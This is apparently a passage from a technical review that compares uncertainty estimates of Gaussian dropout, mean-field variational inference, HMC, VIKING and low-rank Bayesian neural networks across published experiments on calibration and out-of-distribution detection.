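Much of the recent evidence comes from two related methods, binary dropout and mean-field Gaussians with a free variance for each weight. A result for either method applies to Gaussian dropout only if Gaussian dropout shares the property that produced it. For example, a mean-field Gaussian with free variances can give a weight a large mean and a small variance, but Gaussian dropout with a shared α cannot.

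Direct tests of Gaussian dropout have had mixed results. Coscia and colleagues found that empirical-Bayes variational dropout was worse calibrated than fixed-rate dropout on physical equations, but that a version that predicts α from the input had better likelihoods on particle systems. The values Shridhar and colleagues reported in 2018 imply extreme overconfidence if taken at face value.

### Mean-field Gaussians against sampled posteriors

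In small networks, one can compare a variational posterior with samples from the true posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a Markov chain method that uses gradients to move through weight space, draws these samples accurately but slowly. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared mean-field Gaussians with free variances against HMC.

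One task was to separate two classes of points that form interlocking half-moons. The networks were fully connected, with two hidden layers of 50 units. Klein counted points far from the training data as unfamiliar and scored every point by its mutual information, the entropy-based measure of epistemic uncertainty. The table gives the AUROC for seven of the ten nonlinear functions tested.

| Nonlinear function | Mean-field | HMC |
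|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| SiLU | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Sine | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| ReLU | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Leaky ReLU with slope 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Sigmoid | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Tanh | 0.46 | 0.75 |

Over all ten functions, the average was 0.65 for the mean-field posterior and 0.80 for HMC. The accuracies all lay between 86% and 91%, so they did not reflect these differences. Changing only the nonlinear function moved the mean-field result from 0.46 to 0.87, far more than the average gap between the two methods. Softplus, which Shridhar and colleagues chose, was the best function for the mean-field posterior here, but it may not be elsewhere, because Klein found that the best function depends on the task.

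The second comparison used Dirty-MNIST, which adds deliberately ambiguous digits to the ordinary ones. A good network should have high aleatoric uncertainty for the ambiguous digits and high epistemic uncertainty for photographs of clothing, which are not in the training data. With one hidden layer of 100 units, the mean-field network was 96.6% accurate on MNIST and the HMC network 95.8%. For detecting clothing, the mean-field network had an AUROC of only 0.75, compared with 0.99 for HMC. Both networks gave spread-out class probabilities for the clothing, but the posterior draws disagreed strongly with each other only with HMC. As a result, the mean-field network's uncertainty about clothing was often misclassified as aleatoric.

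Klein then fitted a mean-field posterior to the convolutional LeNet-5, which reached an AUROC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 97.9%. Mean-field inference can therefore exceed an AUROC of 0.75 on this task. Sampling this network's posterior with HMC would have taken too long, so we don't know how much better an accurate posterior would have done.

### Small training sets

Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, come close to testing the convolutional method itself, because they adapted the code of Shridhar and colleagues and kept softplus. But their LeNet-5 had a free variance for each weight, so the result still applies to mean-field Gaussians in general. When they describe the network, they do not say whether its layers sampled weights or pre-activations.

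The networks were trained on 500 to 5,000 MNIST digits, then tested on whether they could recognise four kinds of picture as unfamiliar: clothing, characters from many alphabets, Japanese characters and letters in various fonts. The Bayesian network averaged its predictions over 500 draws. The table compares it with an ordinary LeNet-5 and gives the AUROC averaged over the four kinds of picture.

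| Training images | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Bayesian | AUROC, entropy of ordinary network | AUROC, entropy of averaged prediction | AUROC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84.2% | 92.6% | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 88.3% | 95.2% | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 5,000 | 97.0% | 97.9% | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The Bayesian network's advantage is large, and greatest with the least data. When trained on 500 digits, the ordinary network was usually more certain about characters from other alphabets than about digits, with an AUROC of 0.15. Part of the advantage probably comes from better regularisation, though. Raina and Schmah tuned the Bayesian network's prior, while the settings they list for the ordinary network include neither dropout nor a penalty on large weights.

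A better score also helps the ordinary network. One of their scores compares the network's final outputs for a picture with its outputs for the most similar training examples, taking those examples' classes into account. With 5,000 digits, this score had an average AUROC of 0.94 for the ordinary network and 0.96 for the Bayesian one. Changing the score therefore closes most of the gap in the last row of the table, without any distribution over weights.

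On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian advantage was small and depended on the measure. Raina and Schmah took a ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, and adapted it with 5,000 photographs. The average AUROC was 0.90 for the ordinary network's entropy and 0.91 for the entropy of the averaged Bayesian prediction, but only 0.69 for mutual information. For pictures of textures, mutual information scored 0.56, close to chance, while the entropy of the averaged prediction scored 0.97.

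They suspect the Gaussian prior is the cause, because the MNIST network's prior was a more flexible mixture of two Gaussians. The experiment can't confirm this, because the network, the images and the starting weights also changed. It does show that the supposedly epistemic part of the uncertainty can be worse than the total at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

### Errors on chest X-rays

Uncertainty estimates can also be too cautious. In *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026) trained a convolutional network on 39,580 chest X-rays to distinguish pneumonia, COVID-19 and no findings. They gave it a mean-field Gaussian posterior with free variances and averaged 80 passes at test time.

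The main measure, called accuracy versus uncertainty, is the share of predictions that are either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain. A prediction counts as certain if its entropy is below a threshold.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy versus uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field Gaussian | 95% | 0.43 |
| Binary dropout, left on at test time | 93% | 0.63 |
| Mean-field Gaussian with an added loss | 97% | 0.90 |

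In the first row, only 5% of the predictions were wrong, so wrong and uncertain predictions can contribute at most 0.05 to the 0.43. Correct and certain predictions must contribute at least 0.38, which leaves 52% to 57% of all predictions correct but marked as uncertain. A doctor who rechecked every uncertain case would unnecessarily recheck more than half of the X-rays.

The added loss rewards low entropy on training images the network classifies correctly and high entropy on those it gets wrong. This worked well, but the loss trains the uncertainty directly on the labels, so the improvement doesn't mean that q is closer to the posterior. All the figures come from a single random seed.

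Xu and colleagues then tested the network on X-rays showing five other conditions, such as a collapsed lung. With the added loss, the entropy had an AUROC of 0.71, and tuning two temperatures on held-out images raised it to 0.75. Six detectors based on the network's internal features scored between 0.59 and 0.65.

The choice of images may have made this task harder. The X-rays with other conditions came from the same public collection as the healthy ones, while the pneumonia and COVID-19 images came from elsewhere. A network that had learned to recognise the collection instead of the disease would classify the X-rays with other conditions as healthy with high confidence. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such effects.

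### Binary dropout away from the data

Binary dropout did better than the mean-field network on the X-rays, but that test measured only whether uncertainty was higher for errors on familiar kinds of image. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested whether uncertainty rises in regions without training data.

One experiment compared three models fitted to 15, 50 or 150 points with a gap in the middle. The first was a dropout network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.15. The others were a Bayesian network whose posterior was sampled by HMC, and a Gaussian process, which defines a distribution over functions directly. Both of these became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the dropout network's uncertainty stayed roughly constant everywhere. In a two-dimensional version,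 its uncertainty was also constant across a hole in the data, although the network's errors there were large.

Pooling the predictions of several dropout networks, each trained from a different random start, produced uncertainty estimates that did widen in the gap in the data. The networks' predictions were similar near the data and different away from it, so the useful variation came from the separate training runs rather than from the dropout noise.

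The comparison is imperfect because the sampled network used tanh instead of ReLU, and Klein found that such choices matter a great deal. It also doesn't directly test Gaussian noise, but a short calculation shows that Gaussian dropout has a related fault. In the model y = wx, Gaussian dropout gives the prediction a standard deviation of √α · |θx|. With α = 0.25, θ = 2 and x = 1, this is 1 whether the model was trained on 15 points or 150, whereas the exact posterior variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of points. Learning α removes this fault for weights that the data determine well, as in the earlier single-weight regression.

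### Putting correlations back

If independence between weights is the problem, a posterior with correlated weights should do better. *VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that many weight settings describe the same function. In the network f(x) = w₁ · ReLU(w₂x), the weights (1, 1) and (0.5, 2) give identical outputs. A posterior should be able to vary the weights together in this way without changing the fit, but independent noise on w₁ and w₂ also produces pairs such as (0.5, 1), which halve the output.

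Their method, also called VIKING, splits the directions in weight space into two groups. Small steps in one group leave the loss on every training example unchanged, and steps in the other group change it. The covariance matrix of q is

σ₁²P + σ₂²(I − P),

where P is the matrix that projects onto the first group and I is the identity matrix. The method learns only two variances, σ₁² and σ₂², but the projection correlates all the weights. Computing it takes several extra backward passes per training step.

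Fadel and colleagues compared VIKING with IVON, the optimiser that fits a mean-field Gaussian. They used LeNet for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), a small ResNet for CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and a ResNet-34 with 21.7 million weights for Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet. The first two result columns give accuracy and average confidence.

| Dataset | Mean-field | VIKING | Negative log-likelihood, single network | Mean-field | VIKING |
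|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9%, 99.0% | 99.1%, 99.2% | 0.070 | 0.043 | 0.055 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.7%, 92.6% | 90.0%, 92.8% | 0.410 | 0.335 | 0.332 |
| SVHN | 94.3%, 88.8% | 96.0%, 96.4% | 0.201 | 0.302 | 0.177 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5%, 76.3% | 87.7%, 89.3% | 0.536 | 0.817 | 0.407 |
| Imagenette | 87.6%, 84.9% | 88.7%, 90.6% | 0.481 | 0.656 | 0.403 |

The mean-field networks did well on the two easier datasets, clearly beating a single network. On the other three, they had the worst likelihood and were underconfident. On CIFAR-10, their average confidence was 7 points below their accuracy. The error is in the same direction as in linear regression, where, by a theorem of Odgers and colleagues, mean-field variance is too high on average over the training inputs.

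VIKING had lower published calibration errors than mean-field on SVHN (2.8 points against 8.2) and CIFAR-10 (4.1 against 8.6). Mean-field had slightly lower errors on the other three datasets, but the MNIST figures cannot be the usual weighted average. With VIKING's accuracy of 99.1% and average confidence of 99.2% on MNIST, that average could be at most 1.7 points, but the published figure is 9.6. The likelihoods are a safer basis for comparison.

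VIKING also detected unfamiliar pictures better in five of six tests with networks trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. When the training pictures were clothing and the unfamiliar ones were digits, the AUROC was 0.90 for VIKING, 0.80 for the mean-field posterior and 0.73 for a single network. The mean-field posterior beat the single network in all six tests, so it kept some of the benefit despite ignoring correlations.

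### Low-rank posteriors

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, introduce correlations more cheaply. They write a layer's weight matrix as

W = ABᵀ,

where A has one row per input, B has one row per unit, and both have only r columns. The entries of A and B are independent Gaussians. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units normally needs two million means and variances for a mean-field posterior. With r = 15, it needs 60,000.

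With r = 1, each weight is a product, wᵢⱼ = aᵢbⱼ. Two weights that leave the same input share the factor aᵢ, so their covariance is

Cov(aᵢbⱼ, aᵢbₖ) = Var(aᵢ) · E[bⱼ] · E[bₖ].

If aᵢ has a variance of 0.25 and the means of bⱼ and bₖ are 0.5 and −0.25, the covariance is about −0.03. Correlated weight noise in Gaussian dropout also correlates the weights leaving an input, because they share its noise. The low-rank posterior additionally correlates weights that enter the same unit. Two weights that share neither an input nor a unit have no factor in common, so they are uncorrelated at any rank.

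In one experiment, a fully connected network predicted deaths in intensive care, and the unfamiliar inputs were newborn patients. In another, a recurrent network predicted air pollution in Beijing, and the unfamiliar inputs were data from Guangzhou. In a third, a transformer predicted the sentiment of film reviews, and the unfamiliar inputs were news articles. The comparison included a deep ensemble of five separately trained networks.

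| Task and measure | Mean-field | Low-rank | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, negative log-likelihood | 0.401 | 0.433 | 0.300 |
| Intensive care, AUROC for newborns | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Air pollution, calibration error | 0.111 | 0.114 | 0.317 |
| Air pollution, AUROC for Guangzhou | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Film reviews, negative log-likelihood | 0.552 | 0.527 | 0.434 |
| Film reviews, AUROC for news | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

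The low-rank posterior detected unfamiliar inputs better than the mean-field one on all three tasks, but only the difference for air pollution was clearly larger than the variation between runs. It did not consistently improve likelihood or calibration. Starting the low-rank factors from an already trained network lowered the AUROC for newborns to 0.71, below the mean-field result, so modelling correlations does not alone guarantee an improvement.

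### Accurate averaging under shifted data

Closeness to the true posterior, the standard used in all these comparisons, can make predictions less accurate when test images differ from the training images. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) used HMC to average predictions accurately over the posterior of a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. On ordinary test images, this average was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a single network. On heavily pixelated images, it was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the single network.

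When a pixel is black in every training image, the posterior for its weights is the same as the prior. If noise brightens that pixel at test time, each posterior draw multiplies it by random weights and passes the result on. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights instead moves those weights to zero, so the network ignores the pixel.

Izmailov and colleagues proved that the same problem occurs with any fixed linear relation between inputs, such as two pixels that always have the same value. In a convolutional layer, the relation has to hold in every patch the filter covers, so black corners alone do not necessarily cause the problem. In small networks trained on MNIST, they confirmed that HMC samples matched the prior along directions in which the inputs hardly varied. Adding noise to the images along those directions made the Bayesian predictions worse but did not harm the single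 network's predictions.

The problem therefore comes from the prior rather than the sampling. Accuracy under shift improved substantially in most of the tests when the first layer had a prior with little variance in directions where the training inputs do not vary.

Mean-field inference can avoid some of this damage because it approximates the posterior inaccurately. In the earlier regression with two inputs that are always equal, the mean-field variance was far too low for an input that breaks this relation, so such an input disturbs the mean-field prediction much less. The low variance also makes the network less likely to signal that the input is unfamiliar. The experiments on shifted data measured accuracy, so they do not show whether the Bayesian network was at least less confident on the pixelated images.

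Calibration can also be worse under the more accurate posterior. In *Natural gradient descent for improving variational inference based classification of radio galaxies*, Mohan and Scaife (2025) trained a small convolutional network to distinguish two types of galaxy. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of their uncertainty calibration error, which compares predictive entropy with the error rate. It includes IVON in two settings that treat the data set as larger than it is.

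| Method | Test error | Uncertainty calibration error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 4.2% | 14.8 ± 1.0 | 7 days |
| Mean-field, ordinary gradient descent | 3.9% | 12.8 ± 6.1 | 40 minutes |
| Mean-field, IVON, data counted 10 times | 3.1% | 8.4 ± 4.1 | 25 minutes |
| Mean-field, IVON, data counted 100 times | 3.4% | 12.2 ± 6.6 | 25 minutes |

The mean-field methods had lower average calibration errors, although the wide spreads make the ranking uncertain. HMC remained the most reliable method for detecting radio galaxies from a different telescope. IVON easily distinguished optical photographs of galaxies from familiar data, but it scored the images from the other telescope as even more familiar than its own test set.

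A closer fit to the posterior therefore does not guarantee better uncertainty estimates. In these studies, HMC usually helped detect unfamiliar inputs, but it did not consistently improve calibration or accuracy on them.

### Independent weights as a cause

None of these experiments isolates the effect of assuming that the weights are independent. HMC drops that assumption, but it also drops the Gaussian assumption and avoids the risk that optimisation stops at a poor local solution. VIKING and IVON differ in their optimisers and in the number of variances they learn. The low-rank posterior restricts the mean weights as well as the noise, and on the film reviews it was 81% accurate, compared with 75% for the mean-field network.

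The effect of the independence assumption alone is clear only in linear regression, where one can derive it exactly. The experiments fit the same pattern, with mean-field networks underconfident on familiar photographs and X-rays but often failing to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Uncertainty tied to the size of the weight

For Gaussian dropout, the always-black pixels have a different effect. Suppose 100 such pixels rise to a brightness of 0.5, and the prior on each weight is N(0, 1). Under the exact posterior, they add a variance of

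100 · 0.5² · 1 = 25

to a pre-activation, a standard deviation of 5. With α = 0.25 and mean weights of size 0.01, each weight has a standard deviation of 0.005 under Gaussian dropout. The added variance is then

100 · 0.5² · 0.005² = 0.000625,

a standard deviation of 0.025, which is 200 times smaller. The prediction stays stable, but the noise gives almost no warning that the image is unusual.

Experiments by Izmailov and colleagues support what this calculation assumes about the exact posterior. The part about Gaussian dropout is supported only by derivation, because none of these studies compares proportional variances with free ones while holding everything else fixed.

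The proportional spread does have the advantage that rescaling the weights without changing the function leaves the distribution of outputs the same. For example, the network f(x) = w₁ · ReLU(w₂x) computes the same function if we double w₂ and halve w₁. Gaussian dropout gives both versions exactly the same distribution of outputs because it multiplies each weight by its own noise. If the noise instead gives each weight a fixed variance of 0.01, then at x = 1 the product w₁w₂ has a variance of about 0.02 for the weights (1, 1) and 0.043 for (0.5, 2). This matters because Fadel and colleagues observed that IVON learned nearly the same variance for every weight on CIFAR-10, although it could have learned different ones.

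### Position-wise noise

The argument against position-wise noise is also based on derivation, as in the pooling example. None of these comparisons changes only whether the network uses shared filters or position-wise noise.

Position-wise noise cannot explain all of the errors, however. IVON evaluates the network with one complete set of sampled weights, so it was underconfident on SVHN and CIFAR-10 even though all positions shared the same filters. Position-wise noise usually makes pooled outputs too certain, so it could even cancel out such underconfidence on familiar images, but it would not do so on images where a feature covers a different number of positions.

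### A reduced KL penalty

Dividing the KL term by 10, as Raina and Schmah did on MNIST, has the same effect on q as counting every training example ten times. For a weight that the data determine well, this divides the variance by about 10 and the standard deviation by about 3, so one would expect overconfidence.

Mohan and Scaife tested a similar change in isolation. Using the same network and optimiser throughout, they weighted the data by 0.1, 1, 10 or 100, and found that 10 gave the best accuracy and calibration. Their version also strengthens the prior, but the two versions are nearly equivalent when the data outweigh the prior. Narrowing q can improve calibration if q was too wide, as it was for the mean-field networks on SVHN and CIFAR-10. The result doesn't transfer directly to Gaussian dropout, which may have different errors to correct.

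The best setting also depends on the purpose. Toure and Stephens report that a larger KL weight may improve detection of unfamiliar inputs but worsen predictions on familiar ones. Using HMC, Izmailov and colleagues narrowed the posterior far more, as if the data and the prior were each counted 100 times. On MNIST, this raised accuracy on some noisy images and lowered it on images with changed brightness or added stripes, but average accuracy changed little.

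### Too few samples

Sampling error is the easiest cause to rule out. The earlier formula gives a typical relative error in the estimated variance of 16% for the 80 passes on the X-rays, 10% for the 200 draws on the radio galaxies and 6% for the 500 draws on the small training sets. Errors of this size could change the ranking of images with similar variances, but they could not make most correct X-ray predictions look uncertain.

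The number of passes has a measurable effect when it is very small. In the ResNet-50 experiment by Wieczorek and colleagues, accuracy was still rising between two and four passes. Adding passes only makes the estimate of q's spread more precise, so it cannot correct a q that is too narrow or too wide.
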